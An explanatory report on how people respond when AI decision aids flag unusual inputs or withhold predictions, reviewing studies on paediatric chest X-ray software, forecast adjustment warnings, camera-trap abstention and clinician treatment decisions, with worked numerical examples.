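# How people respond when an AI aid flags an unusual case or declines to answer

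## What a flag or an abstention tells the user

An AI decision aid is a program that offers a prediction on a case while a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such aids to read X-rays, and lenders use them to judge loan risk. Developers train and test an aid on past cases, and the accuracy they measure may not hold for a case that differs from the training data. Such a case is called unusual, or out-of-distribution. Some aids flag it, which means they still show the prediction but warn the user that the input is unusual or the output less reliable. Others abstain, which means they withhold the prediction and tell the user so. Answering some cases and abstaining on the rest by a fixed rule is called selective prediction.

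Large public collections of chest X-rays, for example, contain very few images of children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children account for under 1% of the roughly 112,000 images in one widely used American collection and about 3% of a Spanish one. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial product meant for patients aged 19 and over on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under. In a healthy four-month-old girl, the software marked the thymus, a gland that is large in infants, as diseased lung, with an abnormality score of 88%.

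The software could present that X-ray to a doctor in three ways. With the prediction alone, the screen shows the marked area and the 88% score, as it would for an adult. With a flag, the mark and the score stay, with a warning beside them that the image differs from the adult X-rays the software was trained on. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed physicians similar mock-ups, with a short phrase and a red box around the anomaly. With an abstention, the doctor sees only a notice that the software did not analyse the image. Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019), in *Chester*, built a free chest X-ray tool that abstains in this way. It processes only images similar to its training data, because its accuracy on other images is unknown. X-rays from a children's hospital tended to be among its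 outliers.

For the healthy girl, the flag and the abstention both look like improvements. But the same software also correctly located pneumonia on a 17-month-old boy's X-ray, giving it a score of 91%. A flag would have cast doubt on that answer, and an abstention would have withheld it.

### How a score becomes a message

Behind either message sits a detector, a piece of software that gives each input x a score u(x), higher for inputs that seem more unusual. The designer picks a threshold t. If u(x) is above t, the aid shows the flag or withholds the prediction; otherwise it shows the prediction as normal. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of abstaining models, write the withheld answer as the empty symbol ∅. With h(x) for the prediction, an aid that abstains on unusual inputs returns

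m(x) = ∅ if u(x) > t, and m(x) = h(x) otherwise.

The user usually sees only which side of the threshold a case fell on. The message is the same whether the case is just over the threshold or far beyond it. A lower threshold finds more of the unusual cases but also produces more false flags (flags on cases that are not unusual), which take up time and attention.

Detectors compute their scores in several ways. The simplest uses the AI's own confidence, taking one minus the highest probability p(c|x) that the classifier assigns to any label c: u(x) = 1 − max p(c|x). Other scores use distance in the network's features e(x), the list of numbers it computes for each input. The training cases of each class cluster around a centre μ, and the Mahalanobis score is the distance from e(x) to the nearest centre, scaled by the spread Σ of the training features: u(x) = min over classes of (e(x) − μ)ᵀ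 Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ). For Chester, Cohen and colleagues trained a second network to compress and reconstruct chest X-rays, then scored each new image by how much the reconstruction differed from the original.

A high score on any of these is only indirect evidence that an input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this limitation is fundamental. Confidence measures how unsure the network is between the labels it already has, and feature distance measures how atypical the network's internal representation of the input is. A network that has learned only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features it uses to identify trucks. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs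 from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn unusual input scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Larger models, more training data and ensembles of networks did not remove the problem. Some of the most unusual inputs will therefore reach the user without a flag.

The detector's place in the system also limits what its message can mean. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty, where the case lies far from the training data, from ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer even with plenty of similar training data, for instance because two classes overlap. A detector that filters inputs separately from the predictor can normally detect only novelty, since it needs the predictor's output to detect ambiguity. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction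 and notes that the model leaves more cases unanswered when the designer requires more confidence before it answers.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Some unusual inputs have no right answer. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes a knee X-ray fed to a chest model, where any finding about the lungs is nonsense. Others, such as a child's chest X-ray, have a correct reading that the AI may well produce.

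How often it does so depends on the child. Shin and colleagues measured 87.5% accuracy over all the children. Excluding enlarged hearts and patients aged two or younger raised accuracy to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the maker reports for adults. (These figures may be slightly too high, since the one radiologist who supplied the reference answers had access to the software's output.) *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), which had an employee of the maker as a co-author, tested a later version of the product on 958 children and reported lower figures of 78% at ages 2–6 and 89.7% at ages 7–14. The wider literature also supports some caution about unusual inputs. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging AI, and all but two reported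 worse performance in children, with the largest deficits at age two and under. Knowing that the patient is a child therefore tells the user something about the likelihood of error, but much less for a ten-year-old than for a baby.

Whether a flag is apt also depends on the finding. A heart that fills 50% of the chest's width is normal in a small infant and borderline in an adult. In Shin and colleagues' data, only about 12% of the software's enlarged-heart findings were right, compared with about 89% of its findings of pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. A single flag on the whole image would rightly warn users about the heart finding but mislead them about the pneumothorax.

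In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well flagging unusual inputs catches an AI's errors. They simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every input from outside the training distribution and accepts every input from inside it, and ran it with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. When the unusual images showed objects the network had no label for, every prediction on them was wrong, so the detector stopped all of those errors. It still missed the network's mistakes on ordinary images, which made up more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the runs. When the images were only altered, for instance by blur or brightness, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. One network was 93.7% accurate on clean images and still 80.4% accurate after a moderate brightening. These were small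 benchmark images and 2022 networks, so the percentages will not transfer to a clinic, but newer models can also be wrong on ordinary inputs and right on unusual ones.

In practice, the same signal often marks both likely errors and unusual inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that low confidence tends to accompany both, so a flag based on confidence doesn't show the user which one triggered it. Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to each. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 online participants checked a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs, with a yellow border on its low-confidence labels. For half the participants, the model's errors were on pictures of cats and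 dogs; for the rest, they were on pictures of other animals, such as squirrels, which the participants knew the model could not classify. The second group found the model's workings clearer and acted faster, but corrected fewer errors. The groups saw different pictures and had to make different corrections, so the meaning of the flag may not fully explain these differences.

### A running example

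To see how these proportions combine, suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases, 100 of them unusual. It errs on 30% of the unusual cases and 10% of the 900 ordinary ones. The detector flags 80% of the unusual cases and 10% of the ordinary ones.

| | Cases | AI errors | Flagged | Errors among flagged | Unflagged | Errors among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 100 | 30 | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
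| Ordinary | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 810 | 81 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 170 | 33 | 830 | 87 |

Flag precision, the share of flagged cases that really are unusual, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. The other 90 flags are false, although the AI's prediction is wrong in nine of those cases. The AI errs on 19% of flagged cases and 10.5% of unflagged ones. A flagged prediction is therefore nearly twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but four in five flagged predictions are still right. Of the AI's 120 errors, 87 carry no flag. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not reduce that number, because it would flag only the 100 unusual cases, which contain 30 of the errors, and leave the other 90 unflagged.

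The counts assume that, within each group, the detector is as likely to flag a case the AI gets right as one it gets wrong. It flags 80% of the unusual cases, so it flags 24 of the 30 errors among them. Real detectors depart from this assumption in both directions. A confidence score will tend to pick out errors, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies. Cohen and colleagues saw something similar with their redrawing score, since the disease model did better on the children's X-rays as they excluded more of the high-scoring images. The car-and-truck problem of Li and colleagues has the opposite effect, because an unusual input that resembles the training data can get a confident wrong label and no flag. The main result is still fairly robust. If the detector still flagged 24 errors in the unusual group, it would have to flag 36 of the 90 errors among ordinary cases, four times as many as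 expected by chance, to reach half of all errors.

### What the user should do in each situation

Research on alarms has long separated two responses to a warning system, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a flag. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes reliance as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. AI researchers also use "reliance" to mean following an AI's advice, so "trust in silence" is a clearer name for treating the absence of a flag as evidence that the output is right. Experimenters can measure the two behaviours separately. For example, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* compared how readily people acted under a red or a green cue with how readily the same people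 acted unaided.

Overreliance and underreliance describe the outcome instead. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both can happen with or without a flag, which gives four situations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 137 cases. Ideal: examine the case afresh, then keep the prediction. Dropping it is underreliance. | 33 cases. Ideal: examine the case afresh and correct the prediction. Keeping it is overreliance. |
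| **Unflagged** | 743 cases. Ideal: accept the prediction after the usual check. Rejecting it is underreliance. | 87 cases. Ideal: notice the error in the usual check and correct it. Accepting it is overreliance, which trust in silence encourages. |

The user sees whether a case is flagged but not whether the AI is right, so the ideal response to a flag is the same either way, which is to look at the case again. Four of the eight physicians whom Radensky and colleagues interviewed instead reported disregarding the AI because of the unusual-input alert. In the running example, always doing so would discard 137 right predictions along with 33 wrong ones, which reduces errors only if the user working alone errs on fewer than 19% of those cases. An abstention has this effect for every user, because it withholds right and wrong predictions alike. Physicians disagree about whether they want that.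 Of the six whom Radensky and colleagues asked, two preferred no suggestion when reliability was low, while the other four still wanted one in at least some situations.

In the bottom row, 810 of the 830 unflagged cases are ordinary, so the absence of a flag is excellent evidence that the input is ordinary. But it is almost no evidence that the prediction is right, because it lowers the chance of an error only from 12% to 10.5%.

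By these counts, most of the AI's wrong predictions are on unflagged cases, so a design can gain or lose most there. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that the user notices and corrects. A user who corrected every flagged error and no others would have a catch rate of 27.5%. If flags made users less watchful elsewhere, and the catch rate on unflagged cases fell by ten percentage points, about nine more errors would get through. The catch rate on flagged cases would have to rise by 26 points to make up for them. A trial that counts only what users do with flagged cases could therefore report a success while the total number of uncorrected errors went up.

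## Showing the prediction with a warning

A flag can reduce errors only if people treat flagged cases differently from the rest. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reported randomised experiments on three tasks, in which people working with an AI got clearly different results on ordinary and unusual cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) summarises an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on the AI more on unusual cases, where it performed worse. Both results are from earlier AI aids, but they suggest that users don't become more careful on their own when an input falls outside the training data. Later experiments disagree on whether a flag makes them more careful.

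### Adjusting a prediction up or down

The best result for flags comes from a numerical task. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) studied how participants adjusted an AI's predictions. Some cases were ordinary, and others were outliers, described by values unlike those in the training data. The AI's predictions needed larger corrections on the outliers.

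Suppose, for example, that an AI forecasts a shop's weekly sales, and its forecast is 2 units too low in ordinary weeks and 20 units too low in unusual ones. If b(x) is this bias and a(x) is the amount the user adds, the adjusted forecast is |a(x) − b(x)| units from the best possible prediction. This distance is zero for a user who adds 2 in ordinary weeks and 20 in unusual ones, but 9 units every week for a user who always adds 11.

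The researchers expected people to behave somewhat like this second user, a habit they call naïve adjusting. In their first experiment, participants who saw both kinds of case ended up 143–176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. People who saw only unusual cases did much better than people who saw a mixture, so participants were able to find a suitable adjustment for an unusual case. But they failed to switch between adjustments when the two kinds were mixed, as they are for any aid in real use.

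In the second experiment, a warning that a case's values were outliers reduced participants' average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement, a message that the values were ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If participants without any message were as far off as the mixed group in the first experiment, the warning alone would have removed a little over half of the extra error that comes from mixing the cases, and both messages together would have removed about four fifths of it.

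Participants did better with both the warning and the endorsement than with the warning alone. This is a bit puzzling, because if every unusual case carries a warning, a case without one must be ordinary, and the endorsement adds no information. Apparently participants didn't fully infer from a missing warning that a case was ordinary. In the sales example, with warnings alone, the user might add 18 in unusual weeks but keep adding 8 in ordinary ones, and lower the 8 towards 2 only when told explicitly that the week is ordinary.

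Endorsements are riskier with a real detector. In the running example, they would appear on all 830 unflagged cases, including the 87 where the prediction is wrong. A user who took "ordinary input" to mean "correct output" would have less reason to look for those errors. The experiment mostly avoided this problem because its ordinary cases needed little correction.

The third experiment added what the researchers call fringeliers, cases with values just outside the range of the training data. Such cases are hard to flag well because an AI may still predict them accurately, but a simple warning looks the same for them as for cases far outside the range. The warnings and endorsements still worked when fringeliers were included.

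If the shop's flag has the 47% precision of the running example and the user cannot tell true flags from false ones, a flagged week is slightly more likely to need an adjustment of 2 units than 20. The adjustment with the smallest average error is then 2, the same as if there were no flag. At 53% precision it would be 20. (If large misses count disproportionately, as under squared error, the best adjustment at 47% is the weighted average, about 10.5.) A flag that is wrong about half the time is therefore useful mainly as a prompt to find out what kind of week it is. Unless users can find that out, the 35% improvement probably won't carry over to a detector of that quality.

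People make a similar mistake when they know something that the AI does not. Balakrishnan, in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, summarises experiments in which participants blended their own estimate with the AI's, using roughly

final estimate = w × (AI's prediction) + (1 − w) × (own estimate),

with the same weight w on every case. A fashion buyer who has seen a product take off on social media should give the forecast less weight for that product and more for the others. By using a constant weight, people relied on the AI too much where they had valuable private information and too little where they had none, and their prediction errors were 20–61% larger. Listing the variables that the AI uses reduced the error by 25%. Asking people to start from the AI's prediction and adjust it only for what they privately knew cut the remaining error by another 21%.

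Balakrishnan, also a co-author of *Warnings and Endorsements*, argues that the list helps people see when to depart from the AI's forecast and in which direction. A flag alone marks the week as unusual, but the shopkeeper still has to work out whether sales will be higher or lower than the forecast.

### Alerts on what radiologists can already see

In 2022, Radensky and colleagues interviewed four radiologists and four other physicians, who judged 26 chest X-rays with a mocked-up AI and then rated several kinds of alert. All four non-radiologists wanted alerts for unusual inputs, and three of them thought the alerts had improved how they used the AI. Only one radiologist agreed on either point. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists depend more on the AI and so benefit more from knowing when it is unreliable.

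A simpler reason may also be that the alert added little for physicians who already knew the software was made for adults. The unusual inputs were images that looked like children's X-rays, and a radiologist can recognise a child's chest without help. The interviews are not enough to settle this, because each physician saw only two X-rays with that alert. The researchers also picked the images by hand and showed anomalies far more often than physicians would see them in a clinic.

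Radensky and colleagues then measured the accuracy of 33 radiologists to see whether alerts helped them. This second study tested alerts for very low confidence, which count as flags in this report, and alerts for very high confidence, which resemble endorsements. The researchers had dropped alerts for unusual inputs because the first group of radiologists liked them less and because the design seemed to need a lot more work.

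Each radiologist judged nine X-rays with an AI that showed alerts and nine with one that didn't. Both versions displayed the AI's prediction and its confidence, and a heat map of the relevant area if the AI predicted pneumonia. In each set, the AI's confidence was unusually low (51% or 56%) for two X-rays and unusually high (96% or 99%) for two others. The AI was right on one X-ray in each pair and wrong on the other. Radiologists first rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they suspected pneumonia, then saw the AI's suggestion and rated the X-ray again. The researchers measured how much closer the second rating was to the correct answer than the first.

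The study found no significant effect of either alert, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists were also no more eager to use the version with alerts.

The statistics suggest that most participants did not react to the alerts at all. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which leaves out anyone whose rating moved equally far with and without the alert. The test statistics were between 3 and 10.5, and the p-values were 0.69 or higher. Test statistics that small can accompany p-values that high only if no more than about ten of the 33 radiologists remained in any of the four comparisons. The test could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

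Radensky and colleagues give three reasons for the result. First, the flagged confidence levels were extreme, so radiologists could tell without an alert that, for example, an AI showing 51% was unsure. The researchers suggest an alert might have been more useful for a figure such as 78%, which looks unremarkable but could be high for a particular model. Second, the X-rays were easy. To be sure of the right answers, the researchers kept only images on which five expert radiologists agreed. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, participants were correct on an average of seven of the eight X-rays with extreme confidence levels. Third, the alerts were shorter than those in the interviews and may have been too subtle.

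The first reason does not apply to alerts for unusual inputs, which may contradict the confidence figure instead of repeating it. The software that marked a healthy baby's thymus as disease gave a score of 88%, which would not have made a doctor suspicious. A flag adds the most information when the input is unusual and the AI is confident, but Radensky and colleagues did not measure accuracy for that combination.

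### Doubt without a better answer

A flag can also make people doubt the AI without making them more accurate. Radensky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Suresh and colleagues (2020), who gave participants information about a model's training data. When the input image was abnormal, participants with this information were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but they were no more accurate. The same thing happened when participants saw the model's probabilities and these were low and close together.

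Two things could produce this pattern. People may have rejected a wrong recommendation and then chosen another wrong answer. Or they may have rejected more of the right recommendations too, which would cancel the gain. To see how the two combine, let e be the AI's error rate on flagged cases. Let r₁ be the increase in how often users reject a wrong prediction because of the flag, and r₂ the increase in how often they reject a right one. Let s be the share of those extra rejections of wrong predictions that end in the correct answer. If rejecting a right prediction always leads to an error, the flag changes accuracy on flagged cases by

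e × r₁ × s − (1 − e) × r₂.

Suppose that, in the running example, the flag leads users to reject 12 more of the 33 wrong predictions among flagged cases, and they find the correct answer for half of these, a gain of six cases. If they also reject six of the 137 right predictions, about 4%, the gain disappears. An experimenter would then find, as Suresh and colleagues did, that people followed far fewer wrong predictions but their accuracy did not change.

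When the decision is yes or no, s is 1, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Even then, the flag helps only if the person taking a second look can tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

People may also overestimate how good that second look is. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied how people combine their own judgement with an AI's predictions when fact-checking. When people responded too little to the AI, it was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they doubted the AI. A flag gives such users another reason to prefer their own view.

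### Errors that people miss despite a mark

Even a perfect signal doesn't get every error corrected. Harris and colleagues used one in their 2025 experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. Each participant saw five grids of 15 pictures and had 18 seconds per grid to correct the AI's labels. Labels with low confidence had a yellow border, and those with high confidence had a green one. Every grid contained five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. The paper doesn't explicitly rule out yellow borders on correct labels, but it describes none, and participants remarked that the yellow labels were the ones to fix. The yellow borders thus appear to have marked every error and nothing else, which no detector of unusual inputs achieves in practice.

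The group whose AI erred on cats and dogs corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors in each grid (91%), and the group whose AI erred on other animals corrected 4.25 (85%). The second group took about half a second less per correction and rated the AI's workings as clearer (3.18 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), but was no more willing to rely on it.

Harris and colleagues suggest that the second group became complacent and scanned less carefully because the marks made sense. They also caution that the difference in corrections was small and could be due to chance. Both groups had accurate marks, so without a third group that had none, the experiment can't measure how much the marks helped. Harris and colleagues cite a 2024 study, by some of the same authors, that comes closer to this comparison. Participants in that study corrected more errors, and worked faster, with a model that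 gave its mistakes low confidence than with one that always reported high confidence.

The payments in the 2025 experiment hint that participants also introduced new errors. They started with a $5.00 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture that ended up with a wrong label. The average bonus was $3.30, which corresponds to almost seven wrong labels per person. If the penalty applied just to the five scored grids, the errors that people failed to correct account for only about three of these. Much of the rest presumably came from participants changing correct labels. The performance score left out these new errors because it counted only successful corrections.

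The written comments also show that people used the same marks in very different ways. Some checked only the yellow pictures and left the green ones to the AI. Others started with the yellow ones but still checked everything, and a third group ignored the colours. One participant noticed that only the yellow labels were ever wrong, but still did not trust the AI enough to skip the green ones. Checking the green pictures takes more time, but a designer would want users of a real detector to do it, because a real detector misses errors.

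### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the message added, in whether users could improve on the AI, and in what kind of answer they gave.

| Study | Did the message add information? | Could users improve on the AI? | Type of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Yes, it separated cases that people treated too much alike | Yes, they adjusted far better when they saw only one kind of case | A number | 35% less deviation with a warning |
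| Radensky and colleagues, accuracy test | Very little, since the confidence was already on screen | They were already right on most of the X-rays | A seven-point rating | No measurable change |
| Suresh and colleagues | Yes, about the training data | Unclear | A choice | Fewer wrong recommendations followed, same accuracy |
| Harris and colleagues | Yes, a yellow border meant an error | Yes, they could recognise the animals | A choice | 85–91% of errors corrected, but no group without marks |

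The type of answer people give can't be the main reason why the results disagree, although it does affect how much a slight change of mind helps. A shopkeeper who should add 20 and adds 10 has halved the error, but a doctor who becomes somewhat less sure of a wrong diagnosis and keeps it is still wrong. The radiologists in the accuracy test gave ratings on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted every step towards the right answer. They would have detected small shifts, but they found hardly any. Harris and colleagues' participants had to choose a label, and they still corrected most of the marked errors.

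The effect of a warning may depend on how much it adds to what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a person who combines private information with an AI's recommendation. In the model, one of the two main forces that decide whether the AI helps is the value of its information beyond what the person already knows. The same reasoning applies to a warning, whose value also depends on what else is on the screen. A warning next to "51%" adds almost nothing, because the number already shows that the prediction is uncertain. A warning that this week's figures lie outside the training data can add a lot if the user would otherwise have treated the week like any other.

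Information about where an AI fails also helps in other settings. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the effect of giving people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The study had 225 participants and used fake reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds. The descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of person and AI by helping people recognise more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. This greater reliance resembles the effect of endorsements on numerical predictions. However, such a description covers the AI's performance on a kind of case, whereas a flag for unusual inputs usually indicates only that the case is unfamiliar.

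Information is not enough if the user has no better answer than the prediction. Before testing a warning, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues showed in their first experiment that participants were able to make better adjustments. Harris and colleagues' participants could see for themselves that a squirrel was not a cat. It is less clear whether rejecting a recommendation led Suresh and colleagues' participants to a better answer. The radiologists already had good answers of their own, so an alert had little room to improve them.

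This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by varying the two factors separately. The studies were also all short, and their participants ranged from people online to experienced radiologists. A direct test would show the same doctors X-rays they find difficult, keep the AI's confidence at an ordinary level, and add a flag for unusual inputs to half of the X-rays. Until then, the 35% improvement is a good reason to try flags on numerical forecasts, but only weak evidence that they would help as much with diagnosis.

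### When to show the prediction with a flag

Whether a flagged prediction is worth showing depends on how accurate the user would be without it. In the running example, the AI is right on 81% of flagged cases. Its prediction is a useful second opinion for a doctor who reads such X-rays correctly 70% of the time, provided the doctor does not treat the flag as an instruction to ignore it. It is much less useful to a specialist who is right 95% of the time, and may be a distraction. The designer therefore needs to know how accurate both the AI and its users are on flagged cases, because accuracy can be much lower on these cases than overall.

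Agarwal and Moehring offer some support for leaving the prediction visible. In the best policy they found, the AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. However, disclosing the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases this way. This suggests that a visible prediction will often do no harm when the AI is uncertain. The result may not extend to unusual inputs, because an AI can be confident about those.

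The flag also has to tell users something they could not easily see. "This patient is a child" is of little use to a radiologist looking at a child's chest X-ray, but it could be very useful to someone working through a list of the AI's findings without the images. Even the radiologist might benefit from a flag on the enlarged-heart finding alone, because the X-ray doesn't show which of the software's findings are unreliable in children.

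The user must also be able to act on the warning. A doctor can compare the image with an older one, ask a colleague or order another test. A shopkeeper can look up what happened in the last week with a public holiday. These steps take time. Harris and colleagues allowed 18 seconds for 15 pictures, which was not quite enough for people to fix errors that had already been marked for them. If a busy clinic leaves no time for a second look, the effect of a flag will depend on each doctor's habits, with some keeping every flagged prediction and others dropping them all.

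The case for a flag is strongest when the AI remains fairly accurate on unusual inputs and the user has the time and means to check them. For example, when the adult software correctly located pneumonia in a 17-month-old, a flag would have kept that finding on the screen and prompted a doctor to confirm it. On a night shift with no radiologist available, the same flag could leave a junior doctor to choose between a prediction of doubtful accuracy and a guess. The image then needs to go to someone who can read it, whether or not the prediction stays on the screen.

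## Withholding the prediction

Whether an abstention reduces errors depends on how well people decide after being told that the AI has abstained, and most evaluations of selective prediction do not measure this. Researchers usually take decisions that people made earlier without AI and insert them wherever the AI would have abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method assumes people who learn that the AI has abstained will decide as if there were no AI.

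If the AI withholds a share c of the cases, the simulated accuracy of person and AI together is

(1 − c) × A + c × H,

where A is the accuracy on cases the AI answers, and H is the accuracy of people who judged the withheld cases without AI. In real use, H should be the accuracy of people who know that the AI has abstained. If they do worse than people without AI, the simulation is too optimistic. In the running example, where c is 17%, a drop of seven percentage points after the notice would add about 12 errors per 1,000 cases.

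Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, attributed 45.5% of clinicians' mistakes with an AI to automation bias, the medical literature's usual name for overreliance. They identified a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Together, these figures imply about 19% fewer mistakes, provided that clinicians decide those cases correctly on their own and make no extra mistakes when a correct output is hidden.

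Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explore withholding predictions as a remedy when they are less accurate for some groups of patients. Here too, the benefit depends on how well clinicians decide without the prediction.

### Abstaining on a whole case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which contain no animal. The AI gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and abstained when the score fell in a middle range. The researchers set the range so that the AI would abstain on about 1% of pictures. On test pictures, the AI was right 97.8% of the time outside the range but only 57.7% of the time inside it.

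The researchers then showed 80 of the withheld pictures to each of 198 online participants, who judged whether an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No notice** | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| **Notice that the AI deferred** | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

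(The approximate figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report across conditions.)

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, so people did not behave as if the AI were absent. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the notice to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure how long people looked. The baseline also differs slightly from working without AI. Participants had already practised with the AI and did not know that it had deferred on all 80 pictures, so they may have assumed that a picture without a message was routine.

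The bottom row compares an abstention with a flag, which gives the same notice but leaves the prediction visible. Accuracy was about three points higher with the abstention. Averaged over both rows, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Showing people a prediction can lower their accuracy even when they follow it only occasionally, because people and the AI tended to fail on the same pictures. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A right prediction could therefore correct only about a third of answers, while a wrong one could mislead people on about half. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People were also more likely to follow the AI when they were unsure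 of their own answer.

These numbers also show how much the result depends on the choice of pictures. The researchers selected the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. If the AI is right on a share a of the withheld cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

a × 5.1 − (1 − a) × 8.7 percentage points.

At a = 50%, this is a loss of 1.8 points. The loss shrinks to 0.7 points at 57.7%, the AI's accuracy on all withheld pictures, and disappears at 63%. In the running example, the AI is right on 81% of flagged cases, and the same formula gives a gain of about 2.5 points. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti pictures took the same test, the notice helped both, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently.

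### Abstaining on part of a case

Medical aids often answer several questions about the same patient, and they can abstain on some while answering others. Jabbour and colleagues tested this partial abstention with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who treated fictionalised versions of 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease). A patient can have any combination of these, and each needs a different treatment.

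Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. A random 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them. Three of their six patients had at least one such message.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of those 28 were correct. The researchers then compared clinicians' treatment decisions on these items across the three set-ups.

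| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Those predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

(Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.)

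A simulation would have predicted 62% accuracy after an abstention, the same as with no AI. Clinicians actually reached 55%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, so withholding those predictions recovered five of the 12 points lost. Jabbour and colleagues compared both AI set-ups with no AI but did not report a test of 55% against 50%, so the size of this benefit is also uncertain.

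The paper's full title adds that selective prediction "increases false negatives", meaning missed treatments, but this is true only in comparison with no AI. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments after an abstention (42%) as when they saw the wrong predictions (41%).

For patients who had the condition, a wrong prediction rated it as unlikely. Unfortunately, clinicians who saw no prediction missed the treatment about as often as those who saw the wrong one. For patients without the condition, a wrong prediction rated it as likely, and hiding that prediction returned unneeded treatments almost exactly to the level without AI.

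Withholding predictions thus protected patients from the AI's false alarms but not from its misses. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be worse than treating unnecessarily. Even so, a designer who must either show or hide predictions that are nearly all wrong should hide them, because hiding them reduced unneeded treatments by 14 points and barely changed misses.

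### Why clinicians missed treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They also suggest that the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. For example, if a breathless patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, the AI might score heart failure at 85 and defer on pneumonia. The clinician then has a good explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking for a second one.

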